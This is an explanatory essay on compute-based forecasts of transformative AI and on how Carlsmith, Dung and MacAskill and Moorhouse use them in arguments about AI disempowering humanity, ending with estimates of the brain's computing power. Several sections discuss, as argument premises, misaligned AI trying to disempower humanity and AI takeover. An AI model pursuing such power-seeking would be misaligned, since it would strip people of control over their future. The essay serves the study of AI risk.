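# Compute trends and brain comparisons as evidence for near-term transformative AI in philosophical risk arguments

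## What a compute-based forecast of advanced AI is

A compute-based forecast of advanced AI estimates when it will become possible to build a very capable AI system, based on the computing power needed to build it. The forecaster estimates this amount, projects how much computing power the largest AI projects will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. The best-known example is the Bio Anchors report ("Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"), a draft that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the computing power needed by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Some philosophers rely on such forecasts when they argue that AI could disempower humanity within decades, meaning that people would permanently lose the ability to determine their own future.

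### Training and its cost in arithmetic

People write most software as explicit instructions, but for some tasks nobody knows what the instructions should be. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of telling dogs from cats in photographs. Developers handle such a task with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. To train the network, they run a million labelled photographs through it, and after each one an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make a correct answer on similar photographs more likely. Developers train language models in the same way on text. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and the procedure adjusts the parameters according to how far off the prediction was.

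A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a unit of computation equal to one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, however long that takes.

For a language model the sum is short. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its model GPT-3, counts two FLOP per parameter to process a token and triples that to cover the work of correcting the parameters. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 3 followed by 23 zeros. (The sum leaves out one operation, attention, which typically adds less than a tenth.)

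People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-4, its 2023 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, but labels the estimate low-precision. If it is about right, GPT-4 took some 67 times as much computation as GPT-3, a little under two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, took more than 20 times as much as GPT-4. Data centres have grown too. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

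These figures cover only the final training run. "Training compute" usually excludes the earlier experiments, which can also use a great deal of computation.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasters usually try to predict transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by the named researchers, traces the term to a definition Karnofsky gave in 2016. The definition covers any AI system with such an effect, however it works inside. Other forecasters try to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people can.

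When a compute-based forecast gives a date for transformative AI, the date is best read as the year in which a developer could train a system that would transform the world if people used it widely. Because transformative AI is defined by its consequences, readers may mistake this date for the year those consequences occur, but training compute bears directly only on whether the capability exists. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment, and both from the point at which society measurably changes. The gaps can be long. In American factories, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, though software can spread much faster than electric motors did.

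### Requirement and supply

All these forecasts have the same skeleton. Call the compute requirement *R*. It is the training compute that would suffice for transformative AI with the algorithms of some base year, such as 2020. Call the supply *E(t)*: the effective compute available to the largest training run in year *t*. The word "effective" is there because algorithms improve, so that the same number of FLOP buys a better model later on. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with one FLOP on 2025 software doing the work of ten on 2020 software. He writes the supply as a product:

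*E(t)* = quality of the algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

When quantities multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add. If algorithms improve by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, hardware by 0.1 and spending by 0.2, effective compute grows by 0.5. The forecast date is the first year in which *E(t)* is at least *R*. With steady growth of *g* orders of magnitude a year from a starting supply of *E₀*,

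years to wait = (log₁₀ *R* − log₁₀ *E₀*) / *g*

which is a distance divided by a speed.

Take some invented round numbers. The largest run today uses 10^25 effective FLOP, transformative AI needs 10^31, and supply grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The gap is six orders of magnitude and the wait is 12 years. Changing one input at a time gives this:

| Requirement *R* | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Years to wait |
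|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 10^34 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 10^31 | 1 | 6 |
| 10^31 | 0.25 | 24 |

If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement a thousandfold is wrong about the date by only six years. This tolerance of error is much of the method's appeal, but it depends on fast growth. At a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the same mistake puts the date off by 12 years. Growth may also slow partway. If it falls from the faster rate to the slower one after six years, a wait that would have been 12 years becomes 18, and if supply stalls for good at 10^30, it never reaches the requirement.

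Davidson's model uses the same estimates of the compute requirement as the Bio Anchors report, but it allows for higher spending and for AI that speeds up AI research. It also assumes that developers can make up for some missing ability by running trained systems on very large amounts of compute. Its median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors.

Nobody knows *R*, of course, so the forecasts give it a probability distribution. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that the requirement is no higher than that year's supply:

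P(transformative AI by year *t*) = P(*R* ≤ *E(t)*)

Suppose, in the invented case, that *R* lies somewhere between 10^27 and 10^37, with equal probability on each of the ten orders of magnitude. By year 12 supply has reached 10^31, which covers four of the ten, so the probability is 40%. Each further year adds five percentage points. If the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that no amount of compute would be enough with current kinds of algorithms, the figure for year 12 falls to 32%, and the probability can never exceed 80%.

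Time passing without transformative AI is also evidence. If supply reaches 10^28 in year six without transformative AI, the lowest of the ten orders of magnitude is ruled out, and the probability for year 12 falls from 40% to 33% (leaving aside the 20% reserve). Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment in its own forecasting model because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

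That model also accounts for uncertainty about supply. It draws a value for every input from a distribution, calculates whether supply exceeds the requirement in each year, and repeats this many times. The probability for a year is the share of repetitions in which supply exceeds the requirement. As of early 2024, the default settings gave 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, compared with about 8% and 47% in the Bio Anchors report. Epoch AI warns that its figures are not its considered view of when transformative AI will arrive. Some of the input distributions came from polls of its own staff, and errors in any of the distributions carry over to the probabilities.

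### Why a risk argument needs a date

Arguments that AI will disempower humanity usually have several premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), the first is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The later premises concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and what happens when that fails. The first premise sets a date by which AI able to disempower humanity can be built, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists it under "Preconditions: Timelines".

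An argument about AI risk does not need a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Carlsmith says that his main arguments do not depend on the timing, and that he chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. But an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous whenever it came is compatible with its coming in 2400, so it gives a reader much less reason to act now.

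Once the conclusion names a year, it can be no more probable than the timing premise. Each of Carlsmith's later premises is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If the later premises together have a probability of 10%, given that the systems can be built in time, then a timing premise that is 80% likely gives the conclusion a probability of 8%. If the timing premise is only 20% likely, that probability falls to 2%, and stronger arguments about incentives or objectives could raise it to at most 20%.

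A compute-based forecast estimates when advanced AI will arrive, which more general considerations don't. The human brain, for example, shows that matter can be arranged into something intelligent. That is a reason to think powerful AI is possible, but not a reason to expect it in 2050 rather than 2250. A compute-based forecast also fits the wording of a premise like Carlsmith's rather closely, since whether something is "financially feasible" depends on what a training run costs and what someone will pay.

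The forecasts match a timing premise less closely on capability, because the premise is about AI that could disempower humanity and the forecasts are about AI that could transform the economy or do most intellectual work. Davidson says one limit of his framework is that it cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though he thinks such milestones plausibly go together with the ones it can predict.

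### Three questions that come apart

Estimating how much compute will be available is the most tractable part of the forecast, because a forecaster can measure past trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency and extend them. The estimate could be wrong if one of these trends does not continue.

Forecasters cannot directly measure how much compute it takes to train a transformative system, because nobody has yet trained one that everyone agrees is transformative. They have to estimate the requirement from something else, and the estimates vary widely depending on what they use. The Bio Anchors report gives median requirements that range from about 10^28 FLOP, starting from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, to about 10^41 FLOP, starting from the whole evolution of animals with neurons. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year,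 it would take 26 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one.

A forecast that compares the compute required for advanced AI with the compute available assumes that some amount would be enough and that developers will have everything else they need by the time they can afford it. Epoch AI's summary of the Bio Anchors report gives several reasons for treating compute as the bottleneck. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Performance also improves predictably as training runs grow. The relationship is close enough that Epoch AI can estimate a language model's training compute from its test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 on models whose training compute is known.

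That is decent evidence that compute has mattered a great deal, but the forecasts assume more than that. Karnofsky points out that developers also need a way to give a model an enormous number of tries at the task they care about, which is easy for predicting the next word but might be prohibitively hard for running a scientific project. Davidson's framework counts software and compute as inputs and leaves out data and training environments. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, if someone finds a far more efficient way to train and the estimated compute requirement proves much too high. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a small example of compute and capability not rising together: it was a stronger model than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute, although the total used to develop it was probably higher.

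## How philosophers use compute forecasts in risk arguments

To estimate when advanced AI will arrive, a philosopher can use a compute-based forecast's projected supply of compute for a given year, its final estimate of the probability of transformative AI by that year, or only its growth rates, such as the annual increase in training compute.

Philosophers have borrowed from compute forecasts in all of these ways, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, Cotra based her probabilities partly on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. If a critic shows that nobody knows this amount, that is a problem for arguments that cite her probabilities, but not for arguments that cite only how fast training runs have grown.

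### The older argument from hardware

People were extrapolating hardware trends to human-level AI long before anyone trained a large language model. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of the following argument to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge:

1. Within several decades, exponential improvement in hardware will make processing power greater than the human brain's inexpensive.
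2. Once such processing power is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

The hardware trend supports only step 1. Someone could accept every projection of chip prices and still think the software would take another two hundred years. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that recent compute-based models assume a step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI that nobody has demonstrated.

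Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously without relying on compute trends. He starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chalmers concludes that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it. He thinks the main obstacle is software rather than hardware.

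If that is right, cheap computing power removes only the smaller obstacle, and a hardware forecast is weak evidence about when people will overcome the larger one. Chalmers's argument does not depend on compute forecasts, but its conclusion is about the coming centuries and gives no particular reason to expect such systems by 2070 or 2100.

The later success of neural networks suggested a way around the software problem, because developers train a network instead of writing out what it should do. If larger training runs keep producing better solutions, more computing power can partly substitute for the missing ideas, and a forecast of computing power is also evidence about software.

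### The supply: ten orders of magnitude by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung relies on exactly this possibility. In 2024 he published an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In slightly shortened form, its premises are:

1. By 2100, humanity can build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity can build such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
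3. If someone builds it, then someone will build a misaligned version, meaning one that does not try to do what its designers want.
4. If there is misaligned AI with this capability, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung counts an AI as capable of something only if it would succeed if it tried. He suggests reading the argument probabilistically. The probability that all five premises are true is then a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because AI could also disempower humanity in ways the premises do not describe.

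His first premise is the timing premise. By "humanity can build" he means that such AI will come into existence if companies, states and others put enough effort into building it and little enough into stopping it. His case for the premise runs roughly as follows:

1. As language models have grown, they have improved on virtually every interesting benchmark and gained abilities that smaller models lacked. Nobody has identified an important capacity that does not improve with scale.
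2. So the best-supported hypothesis is that scaling up current kinds of models, perhaps with moderate adjustments, will lead to AGI. Dung means by this AI that is superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities.
3. Unless current trends slow massively, the compute available for training the largest models will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100.
4. So if scaling is enough for AGI, humanity can build AGI by 2100.
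5. AGI would typically be capable of disempowering humanity. So would many weaker systems that surpass people only in fields such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
6. So by 2100 humanity can probably build AI capable of disempowering it.

Only step 3 comes from the Bio Anchors report. Dung takes two projected trends from it: computing power gets cheaper as hardware and software improve, and spending on large training runs rises as the economy grows and AI becomes more important to it. He doesn't use the report's comparison with the brain or Cotra's probabilities, so even a millionfold error in her estimate of how much the brain computes would not change any of the steps above.

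Without the requirement, the argument does not show that the available amount of scaling is enough. Step 2 supports the claim that *some* amount is enough, and step 3 gives the amount that will be available. Scaling up a training run the size of Grok-3's by ten orders of magnitude would, on its own, exceed the lowest of Cotra's median requirements (about 10^28 FLOP) but fall short of the highest (about 10^41).

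Dung comes closest to estimating the compute required when he judges that GPT-4 was further ahead of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, than human-level reasoning is ahead of GPT-4. This would put human-level reasoning well within reach, but only if his informal comparison of these gaps is right and equal gains in ability keep requiring about the same number of orders of magnitude more compute.

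Dung considers the objection that deep learning lacks some ingredient of intelligence, such as causal models of the world or the ability to learn from little data. He replies that current language models already have versions of most of the proposed ingredients, and that the burden is now on doubters to specify which capacities are missing and why scale won't supply them. The second half of this reply is weaker than the first, because an undiscovered obstacle could stop progress even though nobody can specify it yet.

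He calls his argument tentative because predicting technology is very hard. He thinks this difficulty should stop people from being certain that AGI will arrive in a particular period, but also from being extremely confident that it won't arrive by 2100. If scaling language models does not lead to AGI, he argues, some other breakthrough might, and there is plenty of time for one. He made this argument in 2023, 67 years after 1956, when the field of AI is usually said to have begun, and 77 years before 2100. Given how much the field achieved in those 67 years, he thinks it wise to give AGI by 2100 a significant probability.

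If Cotra's projection were withdrawn, Dung's premise would rest on this fallback, which is much weaker than the scaling argument because it would apply to almost any goal towards which a young field had made good progress. Withdrawing the projection would do limited damage, though. Dung's date is so late that compute would need to grow by only about 1.4x a year on average to increase by ten orders of magnitude, and a more cautious projection would still allow a great deal of scaling. His argument depends more on step 2, the claim that scaling is enough, which the projection does not support.

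He also uses compute to support step 5, noting that training a frontier model takes far more of it than running a few copies. A developer with enough compute to train a dangerous system could therefore probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it.

Dung supports his second premise, that someone will build the AI, with a different claim about compute. He expects the ability to build AGI to spread from a few companies to many governments, smaller companies and eventually ordinary citizens, because new algorithms are hard to keep secret and compute gets cheaper roughly exponentially. This spread does not follow from the ten orders of magnitude, because the largest project can get more compute by spending more, while a small group can join in only if the price of a fixed amount of computation falls.

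Dung cites a chart of the historical cost of computer memory and storage as evidence that the price of computation falls. The chart supports this claim only if the cost of performing arithmetic on data has fallen in a similar way to the cost of storing it. His third premise depends partly on the same claim, because if falling prices let more groups build AGI, more of them have to align it successfully at the first attempt.

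### The output: a probability for 2070

Carlsmith cites one of the Bio Anchors report's probabilities and does not discuss how Cotra reached it. He uses it to support his first premise, and he calls the AI systems in that premise APS systems, for their advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. He says that he won't spend much time on how likely they are by 2070, and offers "a few quick data points". With the unstated step filled in, his reasoning is roughly this:

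1. Cotra's model gives more than 65% to the development of transformative AI by 2070.
2. In April 2021 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.
3. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median probability of over 30% or over 50%, depending on how the question was put, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066.
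4. The probability of APS systems by 2070 is not far from the probabilities of these other developments. (This is the unstated step.)
5. So the probability that APS systems will be possible and financially feasible before 2070 is about 65%.

Carlsmith presents 65% as his own judgement, not as a proof, and says that it comes partly from a set of investigations at Open Philanthropy, including Cotra's. He also wrote his report there, so his agreement with her figure is not an independent check on it.

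Step 4 needs more defence than it gets, because Cotra's figure is for transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world, while APS systems are defined by what they can do. Carlsmith notes this difference, remarking in a footnote that AI progress which disempowered everyone would count as transformative, but that disempowerment is the result he is trying to forecast and not the cause.

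Transformative AI could arrive without APS systems. Many useful tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, do not seem to require a system that makes plans, and Carlsmith thinks APS systems may turn out not to be very important. If so, Cotra's figure is too high for his purpose. But he deliberately set his standard for capability low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, and those could arrive before AI that transforms the economy, which would make her figure too low. He does not estimate the size of either effect, so the two percentages may match partly by luck.

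The expert survey shows how much the definition can matter. The same experts gave only a 3% or 10% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2066, although that sounds nearly the same as machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Carlsmith calls these answers notably inconsistent and says the specific numbers should not get much weight.

Without Cotra's forecast, Carlsmith would still have Metaculus and the survey. The survey predates the Bio Anchors report, so it cannot have depended on the report, but forecasters on Metaculus in 2021 could well have read it. Both sources collect opinions and give readers no underlying model to examine. Carlsmith says that he can imagine going somewhat below 65% but that anything under, say, 10% seems "weirdly confident" to him. With only these two sources, he could defend almost any number in that range, and his final risk estimate would change in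 proportion to the number he chose.

An author who cites a compute forecast also relies on every estimate that went into it, including those about the brain, and has to revise the argument when the forecaster changes them. According to Sarma and colleagues, updating the compute-based models for faster algorithmic progress and compute growth has moved probability substantially towards earlier dates. Analyses that use the newer trends have central estimates of around 2030 instead of 2040. This change supports Carlsmith's premise, but a revision towards later dates would have weakened it just as directly.

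### The growth rates: another leap like the last one

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite neither Cotra's projection nor her probabilities to support their date. They also draw a different conclusion, arguing that not everything depends on whether people manage to align AI. They expect AI takeover to be one of many challenges, along with seizures of power by humans, new weapons and the question of what rights digital beings should have. They think all of these would arrive quickly because AI that can replace human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

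The timing claim in this argument concerns research parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work that human researchers do. They reach it as follows:

1. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown by about 4.5x a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly 3x a year. Together these make effective training compute grow by more than 10x a year.
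2. GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. GPT-2 gave barely coherent answers to basic questions, and GPT-4 was a useful assistant with more general knowledge than any living person.
3. Training runs can grow by roughly another 10,000x before they meet limits such as electrical power, and algorithms should contribute about another 1,000x over the same period. So there is room for at least one more leap of the same size.
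4. Such a leap is fairly likely to produce models that surpass the best human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain.
5. So AI will probably reach research parity within two decades, and could do so well within one.

They add that developers improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them tools or letting them reason for longer. Anthropic informally estimates the gain from this at a further 3x a year, which would bring the total to more than 30x.

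The growth rate in step 1 is less certain than a single figure suggests. As MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote, informal estimates dominate for the largest recent training runs, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5x to 11.8x a year. That sounds alarming, but it makes a fairly small difference to the date. The table shows how long another millionfold increase in effective compute would take at each rate, with algorithms improving by 3x a year throughout:

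| Growth in training compute per year | Years to a millionfold increase | Years if post-training gains add another 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 4.5x | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 11.8x | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Their own estimate is "just over four years", based on growth rounded to 30x a year. This is slightly low because it counts post-training gains in the future leap but not in the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which they put at closer to ten-million-fold with those gains included. Counting them in both leaps gives about 4.7 years. On any of these estimates, the next leap would take well under two decades, provided that growth does not stop first.

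Most of the uncertainty is in step 4. We can use a growth rate to estimate how soon the next leap will come, but not whether it will be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue by analogy that the last leap, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, turned a nearly useless model into a very useful one, so another could plausibly turn a useful assistant into a better researcher than any human. In effect, they replace Cotra's compute requirement with one more leap of that size. This avoids her difficulties with the brain, but it is still an estimate of a requirement, and they give much less argument for it than she gives for hers.

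The paper's level of confidence seems to differ between versions. One version says AI is fairly likely to match the best human researchers "within the coming years". Another says "within the coming decade or two" and warns that scaling might well begin to produce much less impressive results. It mentions signs that the returns to larger initial training runs are already diminishing faster than before.

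Besides the analogy, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite trends in what models can do, and this evidence does not depend on the compute figures. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored only slightly better than random guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts with PhDs. The research group METR measured the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models can generally complete and found that it was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI could automate many month-long cognitive tasks within three to six years. METR's later *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports faster growth, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede, though, that benchmark tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, unlike much real research.

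In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a comparison with the human brain to suggest that algorithms could improve a long way before reaching a limit. They cite Cotra's estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood uses the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP. (The compute requirement she bases on this comparison is larger.) They then suppose that a future GPT-6, trained with 10^29 FLOP, is as capable as a person, which would mean it had learned 100,000 times less efficiently. Their argument for the date of parity doesn't use this comparison, so if Cotra's estimate is badly wrong, only the amount of possible improvement changes.

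Without the compute trends, the claim about parity would be weaker, but the benchmark results would still support it. The claim about what happens after parity would be weakened more, because it depends on AI research effort continuing to grow at about its current rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse put that rate at 25x a year or more, with a factor of 10 from running models of a given ability more efficiently and a factor of 2.5 from additional hardware to run them on. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

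They leave a wide margin for error. Allowing for slow experiments and equipment shortages, they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require AI research effort to grow 10,000-fold over the ten years after parity, or about 2.5x a year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing, research effort grows 5x a year. The argument would therefore still hold if the growth rates were much lower than they estimate, but not if growth more or less stopped at parity, because nothing would then drive the acceleration.

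## Estimating the computing power of the human brain

Carlsmith's 65% for 2070 draws on Cotra's forecast, which in turn draws on Carlsmith's own estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. He made that estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of arriving at a figure.

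The brain doesn't perform floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count its FLOP directly. Carlsmith instead asks how fast a computer with the right software would have to be to do any intellectual task that a brain can do. His examples include solving a complex programming problem within an hour and taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer would.

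He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the steel's job without learning the smallest number that would. Similarly, a FLOP/s figure for the brain is a speed that would be enough, not the lowest possible speed or the speed at which the brain itself "runs".

### Counting the signals

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a neuron fires, the spike travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount called the synaptic weight. If that voltage gets high enough, the receiving cell fires too.

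Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates what it would cost to model these processes in enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance. To keep the detail manageable, he argues that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the chemistry. The core of the calculation is one multiplication:

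FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith uses an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain does not have enough energy for all its neurons to average that rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that even 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

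The cost per spike is the least certain of the three numbers. If a spike only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, that is one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith's higher figure is 100 FLOP. This covers another researcher's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect builds up and fades, and leaves some room for complications. The lowest and highest values give:

- 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
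- 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Values near the middle of each range (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike) give about 10^15.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if each neuron is treated as a unit as simple as those in artificial neural networks and updated 100 times a second. It takes about 10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the task requires.

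He allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning, though he calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. He doubts that the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, would add much, mostly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as secondary.

Carlsmith's estimate for each of the main components is no more than about 10^17 FLOP/s. He explains in a note that he did not analyse the components independently, so their similarity is not agreement between separate estimates. He started from one FLOP per spike and saw that another factor of 10 to 100 would cover many complications. He describes the result as a plausible ballpark.

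### How the choice of what to count changes the answer

The table compares several choices. The last two figures come from estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008, which Carlsmith reports.

| What the model includes | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike at a synapse, 1 FLOP | 10^14–10^15 synapses × 0.1–1 per second | 10^13–10^15 |
| Each spike at a synapse, 100 FLOP | the same × 100 | 10^15–10^17 |
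| Each synapse, every millisecond, 1 FLOP | 10^14–10^15 synapses × 1,000 per second | 10^17–10^18 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for each neuron | 10^11 neurons × 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| A deep neural network for each neuron | 10^11 neurons × 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| The state of each protein complex | Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate | 10^43 |

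The first and third rows use the same simple model of a synapse. They differ only in that the third updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, which requires 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation. Carlsmith assumes that a good program could skip the updates when no spike has arrived, and he says that his estimate depends heavily on this choice.

The figure of 2 × 10^21 comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. Simple models treat a neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive its inputs, as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the voltage and the spikes, to the millisecond, of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and its dendrites. They needed a network with seven layers to do this accurately, but a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough when they removed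 the effects of one kind of receptor, called NMDA, from the simulated neuron. The difficulty therefore seems to come from those receptors, which the simple models leave out.

Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If modeling every neuron in the brain required one such network, the total would be 20,000 times the top of his range and two million times his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

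Carlsmith finds the result interesting but does not treat it as strong evidence. It was new and unpublished when he wrote, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a smaller network might be enough. Needing a large network to predict a neuron's behavior also doesn't show that the neuron is computing that much. Predicting a hurricane might take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the idea directly by teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can perform, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith says that success would be very strong evidence that simple models are missing something.

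Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites should be expected to add much less because they branch like a tree, so the places where they can combine and transform signals cannot outnumber the inputs. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and transforming a sum takes ten, then a neuron without active dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add and transform 100 inputs before passing the results on, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the total could rise only about elevenfold.

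This argument works best if the model processes every synapse at every time step. If it processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to recompute the dendrites every millisecond, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could multiply the total computation by a similar factor.

The estimate could also be much too high. Carlsmith tries the method on a V100, a computer chip whose speed is known. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick, someone who did not understand the chip would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the method overestimates by a factor of about 200,000.

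Individual neurons may also be too small a unit for modeling the brain. According to one study Carlsmith cites, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so modeling the group as a whole might take far less computation than modeling each cell. Carlsmith says he would investigate this first if he had more time. Overall, he finds the case stronger for lower estimates of the brain's computing power than for higher ones.

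### Estimates that avoid counting synapses

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, measure what the job costs, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process an image. He treated its job as detecting edges and motion, which took about 100 calculations each time in his own work on robot vision. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and he allowed ten detections per fibre per second:

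1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14.

Biologists have since learned that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal that an expected flash has failed to appear. Carlsmith considers two more recent neural networks that predict the spikes a retina produces in response to natural images. He estimates that networks like these would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times as much as Moravec estimated.

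How to scale up from the retina to the whole brain is also disputed. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the scaling factor, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the newer networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the mechanistic one, partly because the retina is unusual tissue. He takes similar comparisons with the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not far too low.

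Physics supplies a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. (A calculation by Sandberg that Carlsmith cites puts the limit at about 2 × 10^22, because it uses a lower value for the minimum energy.)

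To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, we have to assume that a computer needs at most about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That may be false, because simulating a physical process can take a lot of computation even when the process uses very little energy. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this limit.

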